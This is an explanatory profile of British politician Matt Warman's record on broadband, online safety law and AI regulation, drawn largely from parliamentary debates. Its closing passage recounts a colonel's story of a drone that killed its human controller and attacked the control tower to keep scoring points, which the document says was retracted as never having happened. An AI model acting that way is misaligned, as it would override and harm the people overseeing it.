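# Matt Warman on AI policy and online safety

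## Who is Matt Warman, and what was he responsible for in government?

Matt Warman (born 1981) is a British Conservative politician and former technology journalist. He represented Boston and Skegness, on the Lincolnshire coast, in the House of Commons from 2015 to 2024. He served twice as a minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), from July 2019 to September 2021 and again for two months in the summer of 2022. In those years DCMS, which was responsible for digital policy until February 2023, drafted the plans that became the Online Safety Act 2023, took steps to remove the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, and published the government's first paper on regulating AI. Warman had a visible role in only some of this work.

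### From the Telegraph to government

Warman joined the Daily Telegraph in 1999, as Mann noted in *Warman appointed UK Digital Minister* (2019), and became its technology editor. In *Parliamentary Tech Champion*, he says of the job that over 15 years he "saw the internet get into everything", from phones to boilers and cars. His interest in broadband drew him towards politics. In *Ministers Reflect Matt Warman* (2023), an interview with the Institute for Government, a think tank, he recalled writing more and more about broadband policy and learning from this that the policy was hard.

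Warman won Boston and Skegness in May 2015 with a majority of 4,336. He sat on the Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party select committee of MPs that questions ministers and officials, and worked as an aide to the cabinet minister Karen Bradley. In April 2019 he became an assistant whip, one of the MPs who persuade their own side to vote with the government. Whips do not speak in the chamber, and Warman had warned the chief whip that he was not good at being quiet and persuasive. He had been a whip for three months when Boris Johnson became prime minister that July and telephoned to offer him responsibility for digital policy at DCMS.

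### Who speaks for the government

A secretary of state heads each large UK department and sits in the cabinet. Ministers of state rank next, followed by parliamentary under-secretaries of state. "Junior minister" is a loose term for both lower ranks, most often the under-secretaries. Warman was an under-secretary in his first spell at DCMS and a minister of state in his second. The promotion gave him more standing in Whitehall, but he spoke for the government in both posts. By the convention of collective responsibility, all ministers defend agreed policy in public or resign. A minister's answer in the Commons, as printed in Hansard, the official record of what is said in Parliament, is therefore the government's position. Backbenchers, who hold no government or opposition post, speak for themselves.

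Warman told the Institute for Government about a select committee hearing where he gave the government's agreed position, which revealed very little about what he thought. The Conservatives had promised in the 2019 election to bring very fast broadband to the whole country by 2025. DCMS soon thought 85% was the likely figure, but ministers had not signed it off when the committee called Warman to give evidence. He therefore declined to give a number and told the MPs that the government would go as far and as fast as it could. "Everyone was annoyed," he said later, including himself.

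His personal opinions are easier to find in three other periods: his years as a backbencher before April 2019, the ten months between his two ministerial posts, and the time since September 2022. During those ten months, Johnson asked him to lead the Future of Work Review, a study of the labour market.

### What he held, and when

The dates come from the government's official biography, *Matt Warman*. Two official lists cover his responsibilities during his first spell in government, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Digital and Broadband)* for 2019 to 2020 and *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Infrastructure)* for 2020 to 2021. His description to the Institute for Government is the best guide to his responsibilities during his second spell.

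| Period | Post | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to early 2020 | Under-secretary, digital and broadband | Online harms and security; digital infrastructure, including full-fibre broadband; digital skills; digital and tech policy; cyber security |
| Early 2020 to September 2021 | Under-secretary, digital infrastructure | Broadband and mobile networks; telecoms supply chain; cyber security and digital identity; tech growth policy and AI; foreign direct investment |
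| July to September 2022 | Minister of state | Broadband; national security; the data bill; creative industries; a little sport |

From 2019, the government used the term "online harms" for illegal and damaging content and conduct on internet services. Warman was responsible for the subject for roughly seven months, until Johnson reshuffled his ministers in February 2020. DCMS then listed Warman's responsibilities as broadband, mobile coverage, the telecoms supply chain and cyber security. Caroline Dinenage, who joined in that reshuffle as Minister of State for Digital and Culture, took over online harms. The government published the draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, more than a year after the handover.

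Warman's responsibility for AI is less clear. AI was missing from the early 2020 team list too, but "Tech growth policy and AI" is one of five headings in the official list for 2020 to 2021. Either he took on AI after the reshuffle or DCMS left it out of the shorter list. Opening a House of Commons debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Warman said the issue had moved a long way "since I was partially Minister for it". "Partially" is about right, because AI shared a heading with the growth of the tech sector, and the Office for AI, the civil service unit that did the policy work, answered to both the business department and DCMS. The main product of that work, the National AI Strategy, was published on 22 September 2021, six days after he left the government.

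He spent most of his time on broadband. He told the Institute for Government that he already knew which policy he wanted when he first met the broadband team, and that getting it to work in practice took his whole ministerial career. By his figures, coverage of the fastest connections rose from 7% to 69% over that period. He claimed only some of the credit, calling a minister "a small cog in a massive machine", which in this case consisted mostly of private companies laying cable.

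Johnson sacked him in September 2021. The trade site ISPreview, in *Uncertainly Grips Vacant Post of UK Digital Infrastructure Minister* (2021), called the move somewhat unexpected and reported that industry sources were broadly positive about him. Warman said the prime minister and the chief whip apologised afterwards and told him they had not meant to lose him.

### Two security laws

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 was the largest piece of legislation he handled. It requires companies that run public phone and broadband networks to identify how someone could compromise them, reduce the risks and prepare for attacks that succeed. Ministers set out the detail in regulations and a code of practice. Ofcom, the communications regulator, checks compliance and can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, or £100,000 a day while a breach continues. The Act also lets the secretary of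 state name a supplier as a threat to national security and direct operators to limit or remove its equipment. Ministers had Huawei in mind. In July 2020 the government had announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of that year and remove what they had by the end of 2027, and it needed a statutory power to enforce this. In early 2021 Warman took the bill through its committee stage, in which a small group of MPs examines a bill clause by clause, and that May he took it through its last Commons stages. It became law in November, two months after his dismissal.

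Warman can fairly claim to have launched and developed the government's policy on the security of connected devices, though other ministers passed the law. In January 2020 he announced that the government would legislate on the security of consumer products that link to the internet, such as doorbells, cameras and televisions. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and the regulations under it kept the plan's three requirements almost unchanged. Manufacturers may not ship products with a shared or easily guessed default password. They must also publish a contact point where people can report security flaws, and tell buyers the minimum period for which the product will receive security updates. Penalties run up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The bill did not reach Parliament until November 2021, when Warman was a backbencher. It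 became law in December 2022, after his second spell in government had ended, and the rules took effect in April 2024.

Both measures put binding duties on private companies, backed by heavy fines. Warman was speaking for the government when he promoted them, so they are only weak evidence of his own views on regulation. That evidence is slightly stronger because in 2023, when he was out of office, he named the national security work, alongside broadband, as what he was proudest of.

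### The AI paper of July 2022

Warman returned to DCMS as minister of state on 7 July 2022, as Johnson's government collapsed. Dozens of ministers had resigned early that month, including Julia Lopez and Chris Philp at DCMS. Johnson announced that he would step down once his party had chosen a successor, and filled the vacancies for the summer. The trade publication SoloAzar, in *DCMS adds Warman and Collins to ministerial line-up* (2022), expected Warman to take over Lopez's portfolio. The government lists that portfolio under *Minister of State for Media, Data, and Digital Infrastructure* as media, creative industries, telecoms, data and cyber security, without mentioning AI. The other newcomer, Damian Collins, became an under-secretary, according to the government's *Ministerial appointments July 2022* (2022).

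Eleven days later DCMS published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. The paper rejected the European Union's course, which the department characterised as giving responsibility to a central regulatory body. Regulators that already existed, such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, would each apply six principles in their own fields:

- AI should be safe.
- It should be technically secure and work as designed.
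- It should be suitably transparent and explainable.
- Its developers and users should consider fairness.
- A legal person should be responsible for it.
- People should have a clear route to challenge its results.

DCMS would encourage regulators to look first at lighter measures such as guidance and voluntary schemes. It asked for comments by 26 September and promised a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, later in the year.

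Nadine Dorries, the secretary of state, presented the paper and signed its foreword. Her written statement to MPs was repeated in the House of Lords the same day (UK Parliament, *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, 2022). The DCMS press release, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation*, quoted one minister, Collins, and called him Digital Minister. Neither the statement nor the press release names Warman. He had been back at the department for a week and a half, and civil servants must have nearly finished the text before he arrived. He may have contributed to the thinking in 2020 and 2021, when he was partly responsible for AI, but nothing on the public record shows it. He was a backbencher when the AI White Paper came out in March 2023.

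Warman was the minister in charge of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which entered Parliament on 18 July and would have rewritten the data laws that Britain had kept from its EU membership. He told the Institute for Government that its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on the day the Conservatives announced their new leader. He had said more than once that no incoming prime minister would want that, and had asked whether the team needed to prepare. They prepared anyway, and the government called off the debate on the day. Warman left office on 7 September, and Lopez returned to her old job. A revised version of the bill was introduced in 2023 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

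### Since 2024

Warman lost his Boston and Skegness seat to Richard Tice of Reform UK in July 2024, as his share of the vote fell from 76.7% to 33.4%. He then sought the Conservative nomination for mayor of Greater Lincolnshire and was shortlisted but not selected.

Since then he has worked in and around the technology business. By January 2025 he was an adviser to UKAI, a trade association. According to Legal IT Insider's *UKAI to launch legal working group*, UKAI exists to represent AI businesses and shape their dialogue with government. In its own posts, UKAI (2025) described him as a member of its advisory board, a looser tie than the full board seat sometimes credited to him. It also called him a "former AI Minister", without the qualifier "partially". In January 2025 he also chaired a UKAI discussion in Parliament on skills for the AI economy. He is reportedly also a senior adviser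 at Alvarez & Marsal, an international consultancy. One of the firm's managing directors also advises UKAI.

He later became chair of the Cybersecurity Business Network, a coalition of UK security organisations. Turner's *Cybersecurity Business Network Announces New Chair* credits him with developing the Government Cyber Security Strategy as a minister. The Cabinet Office published that strategy in January 2022, four months after he was sacked, so he can only have worked on it early on.

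Warman's roles at UKAI and Alvarez & Marsal give him a commercial interest in AI policy, which is relevant to anything he has written on the subject since leaving Parliament. That interest is not always in looser rules. In February 2025, UKAI opposed a change to copyright law that would have put the burden on rights holders to opt out, and argued for building on the existing law instead.

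## How did he think online platforms should be regulated?

Most of what Warman said about regulating online platforms dates from October 2019 to November 2020, when he was a minister stating government policy. In January 2022, as a backbencher, he gave his own opinion. He still supported new duties for platforms but questioned how much new law was needed.

### Dropping the age checks

Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 would have made commercial pornography sites check that their British visitors were adults. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films their age ratings, was to enforce it. In June 2019, shortly before the checks were due to begin, they were delayed because the government had failed to notify the EU. The culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, apologised to MPs for the administrative error, according to UK Parliament's *Statement as age restriction for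 online pornography delayed by administrative oversight*. Privacy campaigners already disliked the scheme. Other critics thought people would get round it with a VPN, software that disguises a user's location, according to UK Parliament's *Minister questioned on the future of age verification for online pornography* (2019).

On 16 October 2019 Wright's successor, Nicky Morgan, announced that the government would not bring Part 3 into force at all. The next day Margot James, who had been digital minister before Warman, tabled an urgent question, which obliged a minister to answer in the Commons, and the government sent Warman.

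Warman argued mainly that the 2017 Act covered too little (Hansard, 2019). It left out social media, and he said children too often stumbled across explicit material on sites such as Twitter. The planned online harms law would cover those sites and give Parliament a chance to reconsider the definition of pornography. He also thought ministers would soon have had to review the 2017 scheme and merge it into the wider regime anyway. The new route would take "slightly longer".

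James replied that children's charities, the age-checking industry, the BBFC and the pornography sites themselves were all ready to start. She added that ministers had already agreed to review the exemption for social media after 12 months, which would still be sooner than waiting out an open-ended delay. She accepted that determined teenagers would get past the checks, but she was concerned about younger children who found pornography by accident. Tom Watson, for Labour, called the policy dead and predicted the same for the online harms law. When Watson asked what the scheme had cost, Warman said about £2.2 million and denied that the money was wasted.

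Damian Collins, then chair of the select committee that oversaw DCMS, raised the most damaging objection, which was that the government could have started the checks and added the online harms rules later. Labour's Julie Elliott said the same. Warman told her that the 2017 scheme was only "potentially a start" and would have needed fundamental reform once the wider law came in. This did not answer Collins's objection, because the government could have extended the scheme to social media later, and in the meantime it would have covered the pornography sites.

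The case for waiting depended on the wait being short, and Warman said it would be. He told Sarah Champion, another Labour MP, that ministers would bring in this part of the plans "much more rapidly than the whole package". Helen Goodman, also Labour, expected children to go unprotected for another two or three years, but the wait lasted about three years longer than that.

Warman confirmed the decision in a written answer on 21 October, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Pornography* (2019). He added that the government still expected companies to use age verification under the new regime.

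### The duty of care

DCMS and the Home Office published their first response to the online harms consultation on 12 February 2020. Warman explained it to the Commons the next morning, hours before he lost responsibility for the subject in Johnson's reshuffle.

The central proposal, from James's White Paper of April 2019, was a statutory duty of care that would apply to a company's systems. A platform would have to work out how its service could hurt its users, set up processes to reduce those risks and satisfy a regulator that the processes were adequate. The regulator would publish codes of practice describing what it expected, but would not rule on individual posts. If a video promoting self-harm spread widely, the regulator would ask whether the company had reasonable means of finding and limiting such videos, and could punish the company if it did not.

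Morgan's statement, printed in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2020), limited the duty to companies that let users share their own content, for example through comments, forums or video. It exempted services that businesses sell to one another. Warman's account in the Commons, reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary debates, covered four points:

- Companies and the regulator would have a legal responsibility to protect freedom of expression, and users could appeal if a platform took down their posts.
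- Companies would have to keep children away from content unsuitable for their age.
- The rules would be proportionate to risk, and only about 5% of UK businesses offered the functions that would bring them within scope.
- The government was "minded" to make Ofcom the regulator.

The 5% figure is a poor measure of how far the law would reach. It covers British firms, most of which have no comment section or forum, and leaves out the American companies whose platforms British people use most. Warman offered it to reassure small businesses, and it was reasonable for that purpose.

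MPs pressed him on whether the regulator would have enough power. Knight proposed funding the regulator with a levy of 2% of technology companies' UK revenues. Warman called this "a very interesting suggestion" and said ministers would first have to discuss with Ofcom what resources it needed. Under the Act, the largest platforms must now pay fees that cover Ofcom's costs, at a rate far below 2%.

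John Nicolson of the Scottish National Party asked whether lobbying had persuaded ministers to drop the idea of making directors personally liable. Warman replied that "nothing is off the table" and that not a single word of the response "was watered down at the request of tech companies". Labour's Kevin Brennan repeated the suspicion, and Warman pointed out that the published response mentioned director liability. Outsiders cannot check what companies asked for in private, but the sanction survived. IET's *Significant improvements to be made to proposed online safety laws, MPs told* notes that the draft bill of May 2021 allowed for the prosecution of senior executives. Under the final Act, managers can face prosecution if their company withholds information from Ofcom. In January 2023, Conservative rebels won a further offence covering some failures to protect children.

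Chi Onwurah, for Labour, called the plans "overdue, weak and ultimately ineffective" and asked why they did not deal with algorithms, facial recognition and artificial intelligence. Warman agreed that Parliament should have legislated years earlier. He answered her question about internet-connected doorbells but not the one about AI.

### The timetable

Warman made several promises about timing, and the government kept only one of them.

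| When he spoke | What he promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | A response to the consultation by Christmas | An initial response on 12 February 2020 |
| October 2019 | Legislation for pre-legislative scrutiny in the new year | A draft bill on 12 May 2021 |
| February 2020 | A full response in the spring | 15 December 2020 |
| February 2020 | Legislation in the current session of Parliament | The session ended in April 2021 without it; the government introduced the bill on 17 March 2022 |
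| November 2020 | A full response by the end of the year | 15 December 2020 |
| November 2020 | Legislation ready early in 2021 | A draft bill on 12 May 2021 |

The general election of December 2019 and then the pandemic explain some of the delay. Warman also had no control over the subject after the reshuffle, so other ministers had to keep the promises of February 2020. But the parliamentary session he was counting on lasted about 16 months, longer than usual, and the government still missed that deadline.

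He also changed his position on pre-legislative scrutiny, in which a committee examines a draft bill before the final version is introduced. In October 2019 he had called it a "vital part" of the process, but four months later he resisted it. He said that full scrutiny in one session meant introducing the bill in the next, and that the government was "not content to introduce that kind of delay". Greg Clark, a Conservative former cabinet minister, told him that a committee had examined the bill capping energy prices quickly enough for it to go ahead in the same session. Warman said only that he would continue the conversation.

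In the end there was both a delay and full scrutiny. Peers and MPs set up a joint committee in July 2021 with orders to report by 10 December, according to the Commons record published by UK Parliament, and it reported that month, after about five months of work. The government was already more than a year behind Warman's timetable when the committee started.

### Legal but harmful content

In October 2019 Warman said the regulator should protect users from "both illegal and legal but harmful experiences online". In February 2020 the Conservative MP Damian Hinds asked about posts that make self-harm and eating disorders seem normal. Warman said these grey areas were the hardest to tackle and "in some ways, the most important". He saw "no public good in the promotion of eating disorders" and wanted the law to deal with it.

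He returned to the subject on 19 November 2020, when he replied for the government in a Commons debate on online harms, although Caroline Dinenage was by then the minister responsible. His speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *5G Network* (2020), which collects several of his contributions from that month. He said the government would not stop adults from reading or posting legal content, or make companies remove particular legal posts. He then described the policy in two ways that are difficult to reconcile. He said companies would set out what legal content they accepted, and the regulator would make them apply their own rules consistently. Under that system, a platform could allow almost anything legal as long as it said so. But he also said that codes of practice would define acceptable content on subjects such as hate crime and eating disorders, and that the networks would "no longer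 make the rules". That would give a public body a say in what adults could post. Much of the later argument about the bill was over which of these approaches it would take.

The false claims that 5G masts spread Covid-19 had already shown how little ministers could do without a law. In the first ten days of April 2020, there were more than 30 arson and vandalism attacks on British masts and other telecoms equipment, and roughly 80 incidents of harassment against technicians (Satariano and Alba, 2020). DCMS blamed "crackpot conspiracy theories", according to Fortune (2020). The government's demand for "much swifter action" from social media companies, reported in *Coronavirus* (Lovett, 2020), was only a request. Facebook was removing posts that encouraged attacks on masts under its own policies, according to Press Gazette's *Action urged after crackpot theories linking 5G and coronavirus grow*.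 Dinenage told a committee of MPs that most misinformation was harmful but legal, whereas incitement to damage masts was a crime, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. Warman was responsible for mobile networks but played a small part in the public response. In a written answer of 31 July 2020, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *5G* (2020), he said of the supposed link to the virus, "This is wrong." He added that a government Counter Disinformation Unit, set up that March, was working with platforms, mobile operators and the National Crime Agency.

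### The speech of January 2022

Warman had left government four months before the Commons debated the joint committee's report on 13 January 2022. He began his speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Bill Report Debate*, by praising the committee, though he had once thought the country could not wait for that kind of scrutiny.

He said that as minister he had felt "two possibly conflicting things". One was that whatever is illegal offline should be illegal online. Flashing in the street is a crime, for example, and he thought it absurd that cyberflashing, the sending of unsolicited sexual images, might not be. He saw much of the bill as a "tidying up exercise" of this kind. The other was that many existing laws needed less change than people supposed. Constituents who reported online crimes found that police treated these crimes differently from others, and he wanted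 that to change. He later argued similarly that existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do.

The two ideas conflict less than he suggested. Parliament can fill gaps in the law, such as the one on cyberflashing, and the police can enforce laws that are already adequate. But neither step amounts to a duty of care, because a platform can comply with every criminal law and still recommend diet videos to a teenager with anorexia. He had told Hinds that the regime must cover this kind of case. He did not mention legal but harmful content in the speech, although the joint committee had just recommended replacing the bill's clause on it.

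Warman justified regulating platforms by arguing that "it is only right that elected people regulate the public square", which now included Facebook and Twitter. He thought it wrong that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg should have more power than the minister in charge of the bill or many countries' prime ministers. He also wanted the government to regulate online advertising at the same time, and Ofcom to consider the standing of self-regulated journalism.

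He feared that the bill would become "the largest Christmas tree Bill in Parliament", meaning one to which everybody adds a favourite measure, and that ministers would present it as able to "fix the entire internet". The bill did grow, from 141 clauses in the draft to 241 sections in the Act, which includes new offences of cyberflashing, encouraging serious self-harm and sending flashing images to people with epilepsy.

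Warman compared people who feared the bill would harm free speech with people who were hesitant about vaccines. "Rightly or wrongly", he said, large numbers of them were worried, and the worry could itself have a chilling effect. He wanted the government to communicate better and make clear that its commitment to free speech ran through the bill "like a golden thread". That would help if the fears were mistaken, but many critics had read the bill and objected to its provisions. They expected a company facing heavy fines to delete legal posts as a precaution, and better communication would not have changed that incentive.

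### How the bill changed

Nadine Dorries, the secretary of state, had told the joint committee that legal but harmful content was one of the bill's three core principles, according to a UK Parliament transcript. At the bill's first full debate, in April 2022, she said the government would list such content in secondary legislation, as Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) shows. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risk that listed content posed to adults and state in their terms whether they would remove it, restrict it or leave it up.

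Michelle Donelan, who took over the department that September, abandoned this. Platforms would still have to protect children from harmful legal content. For adults, the biggest platforms would have to apply their own published terms consistently and offer tools to filter out subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. Her approach is close to the first of the two descriptions Warman gave in November 2020.

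On 5 December 2022 the government asked the Commons to send the affected clauses back to committee so that it could make the change. The motion passed by 312 votes to 217, and Warman voted for it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Online Safety Bill* (2022). The vote is weak evidence of his views because it was on procedure and all 307 Conservatives who took part voted the same way. According to the Conservative MP Alberto Costa, the bill left the Commons on 17 January 2023 and the Lords on 6 September. It became law on 26 October.

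### The Act in force

In September 2023 ministers added a requirement for "highly effective" age checks on pornography. *Online Safety Bill* (2023), a briefing from the children's charity Barnardo's, gave the deadline as 18 months after the bill became law, which would have been April 2025. Sites that publish their own pornography came under the duty in January 2025. Social media and sites where users upload pornography followed on 25 July 2025, four months after the Act's duties on illegal content took effect. Warman had said that age checks would start before the rest of the regime, but for most of the sites concerned they started later. This was nearly six years after he dropped the first scheme, though the checks had the wider coverage he had promised, including the social media sites that the 2017 Act left out.

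VPN downloads jumped within days, as critics of the 2017 scheme had predicted. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act, and Reform UK promised to do so. X put some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine behind age checks. Critics had expected companies facing fines to be too cautious in this way. The age checks came from the duties to protect children, which the government had kept when it removed the duties to protect adults.

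Warman had also said that the rules would be proportionate and based on risk. In early 2025 several small forums run by volunteers closed or blocked British visitors, blaming the work of complying. Other critics thought the rules too lenient on small sites. On 12 February 2025 the Commons voted 320 to 178 to approve the thresholds that decide which services carry the Act's heaviest duties, as TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) records. The thresholds depend largely on the number of users, so small but dangerous sites, such as forums that encourage suicide, have to meet only the Act's basic duties. Campaigners had wanted the thresholds to cover these sites too.

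Elected politicians can now regulate online platforms, as Warman wanted, but enforcing the rules against companies abroad is difficult. The American message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a US court in August 2025 and refused to pay the £20,000 fine that Ofcom imposed that October. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children.

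The government has since moved towards more regulation. According to Westminster Brief's *Pornography*, the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in March 2026 that cyberflashing and intimate image abuse were now priority offences, which platforms must act to prevent. He said ministers wanted "to go further still" and had opened a national consultation, including on whether to ban under-16s from social media.

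## How did he think AI should be regulated?

Warman set out his views on regulating AI most fully on 29 June 2023, when he opened a general debate on the subject in the House of Commons. He had left government almost ten months earlier and was speaking for himself. The Backbench Business Committee, which allocates backbenchers' debating time, had granted the debate, and he thought it extraordinary that the Commons had never held one like it before. ChatGPT had been open to the public for seven months, the government had published its AI White Paper in March, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just announced that Britain would host an international AI safety summit that autumn.

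### His argument in the Commons

Warman took much the same starting position on AI as he had on online platforms in his January 2022 speech. He said most of the challenges AI brings "will already be covered by legislation", according to Hansard. He gave the example of employment, where an employer may not discriminate against a job applicant, whether or not it used software to help make the decision. He therefore wanted the government to reinforce existing laws and not "waste time reinventing the wheel".

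He then asked ministers to look for loopholes that he thought AI was opening in the law, and he considered this urgent. He gave the earlier example of upskirting, which means photographing under someone's clothes without consent. Voyeurism was already a crime, but the offence did not fit what people had begun doing with camera phones, so Parliament passed a law in 2019 to cover it. The only possible AI loophole he examined in any detail concerned the data that employers collect about their staff.

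Beyond that, he wanted general principles. He thought legislators who wrote a rule for each new use of AI would be playing "an endless game of whack-a-mole", because the technology moved faster than they did. "We cannot regulate in every instance; we have to regulate horizontally," he said, meaning that the same principles should apply in every sector. The first was transparency, which he returned to throughout the speech, but he never said who should have to disclose what, or to whom.

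He also thought regulation should be international, with regional variations around "global norms and principles". He did not say what the norms should be. He hoped Sunak's summit would start the work and wanted academics, parliamentarians and the wider public to take part.

Warman was not entirely consistent about employment. Early in the speech he said that hiring and firing by AI was "much more in need of some kind of regulation" than medical imaging. A few minutes later he used employment to show that the law was already in place. These claims are compatible if the law forbids the right things but workers cannot tell when an employer is breaking it, which would explain why he cared so much about transparency.

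### The AI White Paper

The White Paper kept the approach of the DCMS paper of July 2022, but reduced its six principles to five by combining safety with technical security. Ministers proposed no AI regulator and no new legal duties for companies. Existing regulators would work out what the principles meant in their own fields, such as the medicines regulator for AI in diagnosis and the Financial Conduct Authority for AI in lending. A central team in government would support the regulators and watch for risks that none of them covered. Ministers expected to ask Parliament later to require regulators to have regard to the principles, but they first wanted to see how the scheme worked without that duty.

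Warman agreed with nearly all of this. He welcomed a plan that promoted "both innovation and regulation", and closed the debate by saying he was confident in the government's approach. He gave transparency more weight than ministers did and went further than they had on AI-generated video. He said that, with elections coming, such videos "could already be forced to use watermarking technology", which marks a file to show that AI made it. The technology existed, but forcing companies to use it would have required a legal duty, and neither the White Paper nor any existing British law contained one.

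### The warehouse example

Warman said in the speech that large employers gather data on warehouse workers' temperature and movements, ostensibly for the workers' welfare, and might easily infer from it that someone is pregnant. It is already illegal to discriminate against a worker for being pregnant. He asked whether Parliament should also ban employers from collecting data that makes the discrimination possible.

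He thought not, and doubted that anyone would seriously propose it. As he described the law, "companies can gather data but it is what they do with it that matters". But he was uneasy about relying on that alone, because the data exposes workers to discrimination and companies to legal risk. "I think there is a middle ground that is the right option," he said, but he did not specify what it was. He left it as an ethical question for politicians: "what information is too much and what analysis is too much?"

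His account of the law was incomplete. Under the data protection rules that Britain retained from EU law, an employer already needs a lawful reason to collect personal data, must not collect more than it needs, and generally may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Health data has extra protection. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, took up the example and came closer to the real difficulty. He had heard that when a bank customer pays a firm of divorce solicitors, it is a strong sign that the customer's finances will worsen in about six months, and he wondered whether the bank should be free to lower the customer's credit rating in anticipation. The bank and the warehouse may both have good reasons for holding the data, but the harm comes from what they infer from it.

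Warman recommended a "brilliant paper" on these questions by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford. In it, Adams-Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating algorithmic management*, dealt with software that takes over the work of managers, from hiring people to firing them. They found that existing rules did too little about the loss of privacy, the employer's growing advantage in information and managers' loss of control over their own decisions. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, later set out the proposals as eight options:

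- Employers could not monitor workers in private spaces, outside work or in conversations with their representatives. Nor could they use data to manipulate workers or to predict whether they will exercise a legal right.
- Employers could use these systems only where the employment contract or a legal obligation made it necessary, or to protect someone's vital interests, and only in proportion to the aim. A worker's consent would not be enough.
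- Employers would have to tell applicants and staff which systems they use, what data goes in and what the results can lead to.
- Workers' representatives would receive the same information and could bring collective claims.
- No employer could dismiss someone by automated decision.
- Workers could demand a written explanation of a decision, a human review and the correction of mistakes.
- Employers would have to consult workers' representatives about buying, setting up or changing a system.
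- Employers would publish a yearly assessment of how the systems affect working conditions.

The blueprint offers one way to define Warman's middle ground, by drawing the line at the employer's purpose. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2023), Adams-Prassl's summary for the Institute for the Future of Work, a think tank, gives one example of a practice to ban outright, which is dismissing a worker because the employer predicts they are about to use a legal right. An employer that searched movement data for signs of pregnancy to remove a worker before her maternity leave would seem to cross that line, even if it had collected the data innocently. But the blueprint also restricts collection, which Warman was reluctant to do.

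Adams-Prassl agrees with Warman that discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program does it. He adds that discrimination law works only after the harm has happened, that claimants often struggle to get evidence, and that data protection law has gaps in how it covers inferences. Most of his eight options would need new legislation. Warman praised the paper without endorsing particular proposals, and said in the same speech that "we largely do not need new legislation". He did not explain how that view was consistent with his praise for the paper.

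### Butler, Davies-Jones and the minister's reply

Dawn Butler, a Labour MP and former computer programmer, interrupted Warman to ask about a system that picked only men as potential chief executives because of its training data. He agreed that AI done badly cements discrimination "in the worst possible way" and said this was partly why transparency was essential.

In her speech, Butler said she had once thought it reasonable to extend existing laws, but had changed her mind while hearing evidence on Clark's committee, where organisations were evasive about the sources of their data. She also cited body mass index, which a nineteenth-century astronomer and mathematician devised to describe the average man and doctors now use to decide who can have certain procedures. She said it discriminates against women, Asian men and black people, and that a medical AI built on it would do the same. She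 called for a digital bill of rights and binding rules, and warned of "automating discrimination", a phrase that LBC's *Dawn Butler* (2023) highlighted. Her medical example is harder for Warman to answer than the one about chief executives, because patients have little reason to suspect the formula behind a doctor's decision, whereas people are likely to complain about a shortlist with no women on it.

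Alex Davies-Jones, speaking from the Labour front bench, complained that the government's plan put no new obligation on public bodies to be open about their use of AI. She said the White Paper's "test and learn" approach amounted to "hurt first, fix later". She also asked about regulating foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products.

The Conservative MP Jo Gideon had already made the same complaint about public bodies, citing the Dutch tax authorities' use of an AI tool to look for childcare benefit fraud. The tool's mistakes left innocent families facing ruin and put thousands of children into state custody. When the families challenged the decisions, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

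Paul Scully, the minister who replied, defended the White Paper as "proportionate and adaptable" and said its flexibility would keep it up to date. He said the government had engaged with more than 130 organisations and that industry supported the plans. That support is weak evidence against Davies-Jones, because the companies he cited had an interest in avoiding new duties. Scully did not say how people would find out that a public body had used AI in a decision about them. For the most advanced models, he pointed to the coming summit.

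### Could principles alone have produced transparency?

Warman's case depends on transparency more than he acknowledged. Existing law can deal with discrimination by AI only if the victim knows, or at least suspects, that AI played a part. An employer with a biased system has no reason of its own to disclose this, and a voluntary transparency principle doesn't give it one.

The government's own departments provide a test of regulation without legislation. In February 2024 ministers told them to publish records of the algorithmic tools they used in dealing with the public. This instruction was firmer than a principle but was not law. That November the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the requirement was announced. A batch of records appeared the following month.

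Private employers did not even have that instruction. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AI was rejecting young job applicants without their knowing it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). No single regulator is responsible for recruitment, so the White Paper's method of working through regulators is weak in the field Warman worried about.

Under data protection law, organisations must tell people about significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and people can ask for a human to intervene. Parliament loosened the limits on such decisions in 2025 but kept these safeguards. The safeguards support Warman's view that existing law is worth enforcing, though they are legal duties rather than principles. They give applicants much less help when software ranks them but a manager makes the final choice.

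Warman could have kept most of his scheme and added one general duty to disclose when AI is used in decisions about people. The duty would have applied across all sectors, as he wanted. Lord Harper, who had served in Sunak's cabinet, told the Lords in the June 2026 debate that he supported a short Act, but one that would only require regulators to adopt the principles.

### The dangers he saw

Warman thought the most alarming headlines were mainly about people "using AI for old crimes, but doing them a heck of a lot better". He mentioned images of child sexual abuse and people interested in bioweapons. He also worried about monopoly, and said seven companies held 95% of the computing power used for AI.

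He illustrated the damage to public trust with an American colonel's story about a drone that earned points for destroying targets. When its human controller told it not to attack, it decided to kill the controller, and when told not to do that, it targeted the control tower. Warman then told MPs that the colonel had since said he misspoke and that no such experiment had happened, adding that some of them might have believed the story "just seconds ago".

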